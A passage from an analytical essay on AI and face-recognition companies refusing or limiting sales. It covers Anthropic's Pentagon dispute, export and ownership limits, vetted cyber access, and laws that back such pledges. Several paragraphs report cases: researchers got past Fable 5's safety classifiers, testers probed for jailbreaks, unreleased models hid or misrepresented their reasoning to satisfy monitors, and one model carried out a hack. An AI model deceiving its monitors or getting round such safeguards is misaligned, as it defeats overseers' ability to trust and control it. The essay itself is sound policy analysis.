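In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei, who had just lost the customer to OpenAI, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". The criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI may be able to block a forbidden request if it controls its safety systems, as it says. Anthropic's contract had a firmer rule, but Anthropic had no way to enforce it.

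If OpenAI's safeguards work as described, however, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something close to what it said it could not accept from Anthropic. A safety system that can refuse requests might stop the model at the wrong moment, which was Katsas's concern about Claude. The published terms don't show why the Pentagon accepted this. It may expect the safeguards never to interfere with a lawful order, or it may have objected less to Anthropic's control than to the company publicly insisting on a right to refuse.

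### The case for leaving lawful use to the government

Voters elect the president and the Congress that writes the laws on surveillance and war, whereas Amodei is unelected. Americans who think the law allows too much can press Congress to change it, but they have no vote on a company's usage policy, which the company can rewrite overnight. The D.C. Circuit majority made the argument in constitutional terms, saying that the president and the defence secretary had the authority to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

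Commanders also need to know beforehand whether a tool will work. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer under attack would have to phone a supplier for permission. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

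Someone also has to interpret the limits. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed definition, and might or might not cover a search of phone location records that the government bought from a data broker. A supplier that writes such a term into a contract gains a say in later disputes over its meaning, which may involve secret work. A military that buys from hundreds of companies could also end up with a different set of rules from each one.

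Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief listed in the D.C. Circuit's docket as supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) granted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objected to a vendor that becomes critical to a mission and then "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

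### The case for the supplier's right to decline

The simplest argument for Anthropic is that nobody has to sell a product for a purpose they think is wrong. Thayer accepts that much. Amodei told the Pentagon that it, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another vendor. A government that can buy elsewhere keeps its authority over the armed forces when it loses a supplier.

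The developer may also know things the buyer does not. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not a judgement on how the military should fight. An aircraft maker can similarly warn against flying in icy conditions without trying to command the air force. The Pentagon's answer is that it tests every model itself and has long experience of judging weapons. But tests built around expected tasks can miss rare failures, and a single failure in an autonomous weapon can kill people.

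Limiting use to what is "lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive branch usually decides for itself what the law allows, often in secret, and courts may review the decision years later or never. A use of new technology can also be lawful simply because Congress never considered it. The democratic argument depends on elected lawmakers having made a choice, which they mostly haven't done for AI surveillance.

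Both cases depend on the number of suppliers. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but three rivals were ready to sign, so Anthropic's refusal was not a veto. If only one company could build a model good enough for national defence, its usage policy would in effect be a veto, and the argument for leaving the decision to elected officials would be much stronger.

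The outcome also depends on whether a developer declines a sale or sells with conditions. Anthropic put Claude into classified systems, became useful there, and then kept to its terms when the Pentagon asked to change them. That gave Anthropic more influence than a company that had never sold to the military, but it also gave the Pentagon a fairer complaint. Still, the two prohibitions had been in the terms from the start.

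Someone could accept the government's whole case and still reject the penalties, because the Pentagon could have let the contract end. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a legal blog's summary of the hearing, observed that the Pentagon had chosen a rarely used law over the ordinary ways of ending a relationship with a supplier. The government's best reply is that ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sell to it. Lin answered that procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem.

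### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $25 million a quarter. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, so the contract made up at most about 0.15% of that. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the customer, and under a simple model in which a firm weighs lost profit against reputation, it would keep refusing.

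The penalties were meant to change that calculation. Anthropic told Lin's court that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about being associated with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-military agency.

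These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic produced them while asking a court for protection, which gave it strong reason to describe the harm as severe. The range of 50% to 100% is also very wide, and most of the figures are forecasts of what would happen if nobody stopped the government. Reuters reported in September that the company says the designation "has cost it" billions, a stronger claim than it made in Lin's court. But her March order had lifted most of the measures within weeks, so the losses to date are probably well below the forecast.

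The government cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that the company had suffered no real stigma. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. The growth is also weak evidence of what Anthropic would have taken in without the dispute. If that figure were $18 billion for the quarter, to use an invented number, the refusal would have cost the company about $1 billion even though its revenue had multiplied.

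The lost government business may also overstate the net cost of Anthropic's refusal. Some customers and employees may have come to the company because it refused, and the gain from them could even exceed the loss. Nobody outside the company can separate these effects from the general growth in demand for AI. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the label created uncertainty about that sale for months.

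The measures may also affect other companies. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 employees of AI companies said the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. That would matter for sales refusals generally, because outsiders can't hold a company to a limit they don't know about.

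It is harder to show that the threat changed what rivals signed. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before the designation, and OpenAI had been negotiating before Hegseth announced it. Google agreed afterwards, but it had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance a year earlier. The labs that conceded had mostly been moving toward agreement already, for ordinary commercial and political reasons.

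Anthropic kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has access to rival models on less restrictive terms, so by the test applied to the face recognition pledges, it has bypassed Anthropic's refusal, at least for general military work. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has used any company's model for either prohibited purpose.

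## Limits on who may use a frontier model

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over what an existing customer could do with Claude. Frontier labs also decide who can become a customer. They may exclude a company because of its location or ownership, or offer risky capabilities only to users who can show they need them for legitimate work, such as defending computer networks. Anthropic has also withheld a model from almost everyone until it judged a general release safe.

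The table compares these restrictions. The last column is partly inference, since labs rarely publish what a refusal costs them.

| Restriction | What the lab checks | When | What the lab gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or ownership | Where the customer is and who controls it | Before access, or later if the lab discovers a hidden owner | All sales to the excluded companies |
| Vetted purpose | The user's identity, employer, type of work and account security | When the user applies for fewer restrictions; automated filters still check each request | Users who fail or avoid the vetting, and harmless requests that the filters block |
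| Holding a model back | Whether the safeguards are good enough for the public | Before general release | Nearly all sales of that model in the meantime |

### Country and ownership

Anthropic already barred companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from buying its services when it tightened its rules in September 2025. Some had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rule bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates. That includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

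A software firm in Singapore would therefore lose access if a Chinese company owned 60% of it through a holding company in a third country. If the Chinese company owned 40%, the firm would fall below the ownership threshold but might still lose access under the general wording about control.

Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally force companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also wanted to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. The rule therefore serves Anthropic's commercial interests as well as its security aims.

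Blocking sales to Chinese firms still cost Anthropic money. An executive told the Financial Times that the lost revenue would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic took in $1.4 billion that quarter. If the loss was $200 million a year, it was a little under 4% of annual sales at that rate, and twice the Pentagon contract's maximum annual value. None of the companies that made face recognition pledges is known to have given up that much.

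Anthropic's policy newly excluded Chinese-owned companies that operate outside China. Limits based on location already existed. OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), which carried an AFP report. Semafor's claim that this was the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China is therefore too broad.

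The Decoder reported that the Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms the rule could affect. All three develop their own AI models, so they can replace much of what Anthropic refuses to sell them, though perhaps with less capable ones.

A lab can look up a company's owners, at least in countries with good public registers, but it knows much less about individual users. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to shut out foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Although the suspension was a response to a legal order, a voluntary rule based on nationality would run into the same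 problem.

People whom a lab excludes can also buy access from someone who has it. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. It said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). When someone resells access illicitly, the lab sees an approved account and may not know who is using it.

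The NCSC's account is evidence that excluded users can get capable AI, but not that they can get the most powerful models. The agency said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which doesn't require a frontier model, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

### Vetted access for cyber work

A criminal and a defender checking that a repair works might use identical words to ask for code that exploits a known software flaw, so OpenAI looks at who is asking. It began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In April it set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

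By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ, using a published flaw in web software as an example:

- The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit and offers defensive help instead.
- For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a practice server to test it on, but will not run it against a live website.
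- GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to a smaller group after stricter checks, also prepares the test against a live target.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. Restricting access to GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore limits what users may do with an ability that the public model already has. The restriction depends on the public model's safeguards as much as on the vetting of users.

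OpenAI partly automates its identity checks. From June 2026 it also required individuals with the most permissive access to protect their accounts against phishing, which makes it harder for a criminal to steal an approved account. It is harder to check what a user is doing. Verifying a security professional's identity would not reveal whether they were attacking a network without its owner's permission. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had authorisation.

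OpenAI also warned that it might limit the use of these models by customers who want it to keep no record of their requests, especially those who come through another company's platform. It may lose customers who need secrecy as a result.

Anthropic was more restrictive that April. It was giving about 40 organisations access to its most cyber-capable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI said that no one should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Small hospitals and volunteer software projects need protection too, and are unlikely to be on a list of 40. But with only 40 organisations, a lab can know each one and has fewer accounts that someone could steal or resell.

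Google was among the organisations with access to Anthropic's model. On a benchmark of complete cyberattacks, Anthropic's model succeeded in 29% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, scored zero. By that measure, Google had less cyberattack capability to restrict at the time.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced that model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and decided against a general release. In the system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". It gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

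Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. WaveSpeedAI, a company that provides access to AI models, quoted Anthropic as saying that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". But Anthropic also said that it eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy models of that class safely at scale, once it had developed safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

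Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to Glasswing partners at first. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests.

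Going by Anthropic's April wording, the release was a planned stage, since the company had already said it wanted to release models this capable. Mythos Preview itself remained restricted to Glasswing partners, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. In September Anthropic repeated the arrangement, releasing Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations.

The speed of the release is the reason to suspect a lapse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. "Strong enough" is not a measurable threshold, and Anthropic itself decided when it had met the condition. Google's 2018 pledge had the same weakness. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to decide quickly, because it could not sell the model widely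 until it judged the safeguards strong enough.

There is some evidence that the safeguards had improved. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic said that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible and that it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. That is a lower standard than the public may have inferred from the April condition.

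The June export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. If Anthropic's account is right, the researchers got past the safeguards without gaining access to the abilities that had made Mythos Preview dangerous.

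It also matters whether Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to justify the restriction. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measured exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

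The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, but spending by Anthropic and others on the search could explain much of the increase. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

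Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that the danger was not just hype. It expected companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks if these abilities became widely available. This supports the April restriction, but it doesn't settle whether June was too early, because the review assessed the model's abilities and not the safeguards on Fable 5.

The release was therefore more likely a planned stage than a lapse, although Anthropic defined the plan so loosely that almost any release date would have fit it.

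### How soon others caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explained that commentators who thought the two models were equally good at cyber tasks were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Glasswing partners received was much better at exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of the trend.

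Mythos Preview also led in AISI's tests. In one simulated network, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed. But by 1 December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the institute's hardest simulation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The institute tested both with their safeguards off. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival therefore lasted less than eight months, about as long as one would expect for a model seven months ahead of the trend.

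It is harder to tell how open-weight models compare with Mythos Preview. The security startup AISLE said that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, but recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reproduced the exploit in the Amazon report, but so did Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, so the task did not require Mythos-level ability. These results suggest that open models can do some useful cyber work, but do not show that they had matched Mythos Preview by June.

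### Keeping models inside the lab

By November 2026 some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were considering a much broader restriction. More than two dozen sources described the debate to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

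Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, avoids relying on filters that someone may get around, and leaves no customer accounts to steal or resell. Under one version of the proposal, outsiders would still benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Mills gives good grounds for this objection. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

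Refusing to sell a product protects people from what a buyer might do with it. Rekognition could not search for a suspect until someone gave it a photograph, so withholding it from the police kept them from misusing it. But a model that can break into other computers during a test is dangerous before anyone buys it. The lab also has to control how it trains and uses the model, and a promise not to sell doesn't ensure that.

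The objection is also convenient for a company that makes money from releases, and some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company has yet promised to keep any class of model internal.

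A lab that kept a model internal could still benefit commercially from it by using it for its own research or to build products. Anthropic and OpenAI have already used unreleased models to prove mathematical results. An internal-only rule might therefore last longer than an ordinary refusal to sell. However, it would leave the most powerful models with a few companies and give outsiders less opportunity to examine them.

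### Comparison with the face recognition promises

The companies that stopped selling face recognition to police had a small share of that market. Anthropic was in a much stronger position in April 2026, when no other company was selling a model that could exploit software flaws as well as Mythos Preview. In the replacement calculation, it was withholding nearly the whole supply of that level of ability. Its ownership rule is closer to the face recognition pledges, because Chinese companies can use other models.

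Mythos Preview also took longer to replace than Amazon's face recognition. Police could turn to NEC or Clearview on the day Amazon announced its moratorium, whereas OpenAI took months to match Mythos Preview. In cybersecurity, a few months give companies time to repair software before attackers get a similar tool, and the Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to do that. Delaying police use of face recognition gave lawmakers time to act, but people could do little to protect themselves from being searched. A temporary refusal can therefore achieve more with a cyber-capable model, even if rivals eventually replace the model completely.

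Frontier labs can also withdraw access quickly, as Anthropic did for every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon could close a police department's Rekognition account just as easily, but it would first have to learn that the department was breaking the rules. Anthropic now keeps all requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud. This gives Anthropic evidence that it lacked when Rafael, the Israeli arms maker, bought access to Claude through Amazon.

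By the time a lab closes an account, though, the user may already have what they wanted. An attacker can keep the exploit a model wrote, and a competitor can keep a model it trained on Claude's answers.

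## When a pledge needs backing by law

A company can reword or drop a sales refusal because nobody outside it has a right to enforce the promise. The public gave Amazon nothing in return for its 2020 moratorium, so no one has a contract to sue over. Law can turn a refusal into a duty and bind the customer and competitors, whom a pledge leaves free. But a law doesn't always outlast a pledge. Virginia and New Orleans both repealed bans on police face recognition within two years, while Amazon's moratorium was still in force in May 2026.

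### What each legal tool repairs

A ban on use applies to the buyer, so it works whichever company is selling. In the earlier example, a refusal by a company with 2% of the market prevented two of every thousand searches. A ban on use that police obeyed 80% of the time (also an invented number) would prevent 800 of every thousand. Such a ban also helps a supplier that fears retaliation, because an agency has little ground for punishing a company that withholds something the agency may not use.

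A ban on sales applies to every seller under the government's jurisdiction. It stops a company from resuming sales when the protests fade and domestic competitors from selling to the customer instead. The customer may still buy abroad or keep using software it already has.

Under a licensing or vetting rule, an official must approve a product, a seller or a sale in advance. The export licences IBM asked for in 2020 would have worked this way. A licence can name the final user and forbid resale, which suits products that pass through several firms.

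Liability lets injured people, or a public official acting for them, sue after a breach. It gives outsiders a reason to look for breaches and lets them obtain company records once a case has begun. A court-approved settlement turns one company's promise into an order, and breaking it is contempt of court. Deception law penalises a company for misleading the public about what it does.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Failures it can repair | Main gap |
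|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | The buyer | Lapse, resale, replacement, retaliation | Other bodies that run searches for the buyer |
| Ban on sale | All sellers within reach | Lapse, replacement | Foreign sellers and existing copies |
| Licensing or vetting | Anyone who needs approval | Resale, replacement | Officials may approve too easily, or use the power to punish a seller |
| Liability | Whoever breaks the duty | Narrowing, resale | It usually comes after the harm |
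| Court-enforced settlement | The company that signed | Lapse, narrowing | Competitors, and any expiry date |
| Deception law | The company that made the promise | Secret lapse or narrowing | Promises that are vague or openly withdrawn |

### Bans on police use and the ways around them

San Francisco was the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, 2019). By the end of 2021, about two dozen state and local governments had restricted the technology, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (*U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises*, 2022).

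Several of these laws were short-lived. Virginia ended its ban on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020, according to CPO Magazine, and reversed it in July 2022. State senators added an expiry date to California's 2019 ban on face recognition in police body cameras and other mobile devices. An attempt to make the ban permanent failed, and it expired after three years.

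Rising crime explains part of the retreat. New Orleans recorded 67% more homicides over two years than over the previous two, and its police superintendent said officers needed every tool. The technology had also become more accurate in federal tests, which weakened an argument against it that had persuaded many lawmakers.

Repealing a law is still harder than changing a company's terms of service. The New Orleans council had to vote in public, and the mayor had to sign the ordinance. *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), a statement from the Security Industry Association, the vendors' lobby group, describes some "guardrails" that the new law kept. Police could use face recognition only for specific violent crimes, and trained examiners at a state facility oversaw the searches. Many bans also survived, and a later count by the same group listed bans in 21 cities or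 counties across 11 states, plus a statewide ban in Vermont.

Where bans on facial recognition remained, some police asked other agencies to run searches for them. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* summarises a Washington Post investigation of San Francisco and Austin, Texas. San Francisco's police made at least five such requests, some to a regional intelligence centre and others to the police in neighbouring Daly City, but none produced a match. Austin's police made 13 recorded requests to a neighbouring department, and some led to arrests.

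With certain exceptions, Austin's law barred city employees from using face recognition or "information obtained" from it. Austin officers nevertheless emailed an officer in the suburb of Leander, who ran searches on his department's Clearview account and sent back the results. Clearview forbids police customers from sharing accounts, but the Austin officers didn't need to log in.

Eighteen requests are few for two large cities, so the bans may have prevented many more searches than police sent elsewhere. But the count includes only requests that reporters could document. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said that police were "using it but not saying they are using it".

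The rules in New Orleans had a different gap, because they were written on the assumption that police would do the searching. Private property owners sent video from some 200 cameras to a nonprofit called Project NOLA, whose system scanned passers-by for people on wanted lists and alerted officers through an app. According to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025), the system contributed to dozens of arrests from 2023 onwards, and shortly before the Washington Post reported on it, the police said they would suspend its use.

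Police can also choose software that the law doesn't define as face recognition. Veritone's Track product follows people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories, which puts it outside most laws on biometric data. A legislature can define the customer or the product too narrowly, just as the companies did in the promises that proved weak. But it can then amend the definition for every supplier, not just one company.

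### The Clearview settlement and Erie County's law

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to notify people and get their written consent before collecting their faceprints, and lets people sue companies that don't. EPIC's *Clearview AI Banned From Selling Facial Recognition Database Access to Companies* (2022) identifies this right to sue as the basis of the case against Clearview. The ACLU and groups representing survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and others sued the company in May 2020, and a court signed the resulting consent order on 11 May 2022.

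Under the settlement described in the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*, Clearview may never again give most private companies and individuals nationwide access to its database. For five years it may not supply any public body in Illinois, including the police. It also had to stop giving individual officers free trial accounts without their employers' knowledge.

The settlement did not restrict Clearview's main business, since police outside Illinois could keep buying from it. Clearview may also supply its database to banks and sell its matching algorithm, without the database, to any company, according to a press extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. The ban on supplying Illinois police will end in May 2027 unless it is extended.

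Clearview gave up little when it signed the agreement. The Verge reported that it formalised steps the company had already taken, and Clearview's chief executive said the company had no plans at the time to supply the database to anyone but government agencies. The case is especially relevant to voluntary refusals because Clearview had already mostly stopped selling to private companies, and the order prevents it from starting again when the market improves. No such order backed Axon's pause, so Axon could end it by announcing a trial.

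A 2026 law in Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, bars all commercial establishments from collecting, using or selling customers' biometric data, including face scans. Maung (2026) reported in *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition* that the law followed a disclosure by the supermarket chain Wegmans. County legislators approved it seven to three, on party lines, according to Audacy. It took effect on 5 June 2026, according to Barclay Damon's *Have You Complied With Erie County's New Biometric Privacy Law?* (2026).

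Erie County's biometrics law requires a shop that already holds biometric data to declare it and delete it. Violators get 30 days to correct the problem. After that, they face fines of $1,000 a day for continued collection and up to $5,000 a day for failing to delete old data, according to the county's *County Executive Poloncarz Signs Biometrics Bill Into Law*. A year of continued collection would cost a business about $365,000, enough to deter a single shop but perhaps not a large chain. The county's consumer protection director enforces the law.

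Under Erie County's law, a supplier that refuses to equip a shop no longer loses the sale to a less scrupulous one. But the law doesn't apply to the police. *Erie County Becomes First County in New York State to Ban Collection* (Copeland and Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for government agencies, financial institutions and disclosure under a warrant or subpoena. The law may still limit what governments can obtain, because shops can't hand over data they never collected. One Buffalo resident, a former refugee, asked Maung what would happen if immigration authorities got access to shops' databases.

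### Live recognition in Europe

The European Union's AI Act restricts the police directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited them from using live face recognition in public places, with limited exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

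A police force also needs approval from a court or an independent authority, and a national law that allows the use. In an emergency, it may start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The Act is less strict about searches of recorded footage, which are far more common. It doesn't apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover most of the customers in the cases involving Israel's military even if they were in Europe.

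The same article bans both the sale and the use of AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, which is close to how Clearview assembled its collection. For live recognition, lawmakers banned police use but not sale, so a European vendor may still sell a system to police who have permission to use it.

Britain has no equivalent statute, and in April 2026 its High Court ruled on whether the Metropolitan Police's own policy was an adequate substitute. One claimant, Silkie Carlo, runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The other, Shaun Thompson, was walking near London Bridge when a live facial recognition system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watch list. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

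In the High Court case *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claimants argued that the policy on live face recognition left officers too much discretion over where to use it and against whom, so the policy lacked the "quality of law" that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. They did not argue that the technology was unlawful in itself. The court dismissed the claim. In its summary, it pointed out that police may deploy the system only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The policy also sets criteria for watch lists and requires senior approval.

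The ruling was narrow, since the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. The law firm CMS notes in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* that a discrimination claim with proper evidence might succeed. Earlier litigation had also improved the rules. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found another force's framework too vague about who could be on a watch list, and the Metropolitan Police's policy now specifies this.

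Still, the police wrote this "law" and can revise it. A company that had promised not to sell until there was a law compatible with human rights could resume sales by citing a policy written by the very customer it had refused. The British government has since announced what it calls stronger laws on police use.

### Can a broken promise be deceptive?

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect their choices.

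The commission applied this to face recognition in a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it settled in 2021. It alleged that Everalbum had told users it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, when for most users it was on by default and couldn't be turned off. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

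A pledge not to sell to the police is harder to enforce this way. Everalbum misled users about what happened to their own photos. A sheriff's access to Rekognition affects Amazon's cloud storage customers much less directly, so Amazon could argue that its promise was not material to their purchase. Shareholders might have a claim under securities law if a false statement about the moratorium affected the share price. No regulator appears to have brought a case over any of the four face recognition pledges.

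Deception law also leaves a company free to drop a pledge openly, as Google did when it deleted its AI principles on weapons and surveillance. The law would be most useful against a secret breach, such as a company knowingly letting a police department match faces while telling the public that it forbids this.

Legal enforcement could make promises less useful, because a company that fears a lawsuit will word them narrowly or vaguely. Amazon's 2022 proxy statement described its moratorium only as narrowly as the terms supported. If a pledge uses an undefined phrase, like IBM's "general purpose", a regulator would have little to disprove.

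### What happened while companies waited for Congress

In June 2020 Amazon hoped that Congress would pass rules within a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell until there was a national law. Microsoft had argued for regulation before it made any pledge. Its *Facial recognition technology* (2018) said that restraint by one or several companies would not solve the problem if others kept selling, and that governments would probably find another supplier.

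On 25 June 2020, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley and two members of the House announced a bill to stop government use of biometric technology. In their press release, which the surveillance research site IPVM reposted, they said the bill followed the companies' recent pledges. This is slight evidence that a refusal can encourage legislation, though they also cited reports about police use, which might have prompted the bill anyway.

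The bill did not advance. Its supporters tried again in 2021 (Biometric Update, *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*) and in 2023 (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*, 2023). In February 2026 some of them introduced a narrower bill to ban face recognition at two immigration agencies, ICE and CBP (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). In September 2026 they reintroduced the full moratorium.

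IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) describes the current version of the bill. It would bar federal agencies from using systems that identify people by face, voice or gait, and only a later act of Congress could lift the ban. State and local governments would have to adopt similar moratoriums to receive certain federal grants. Courts could not admit evidence obtained in breach of the law, and people could sue if an agency had used their biometric data unlawfully.

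This bill would fix several weaknesses of the pledges. It would cover the federal agencies that Amazon and Microsoft left out or would not discuss, apply regardless of who supplies the software, and let affected people go to court. It would cover police departments only indirectly, through the grants. All its sponsors are Democrats, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month.

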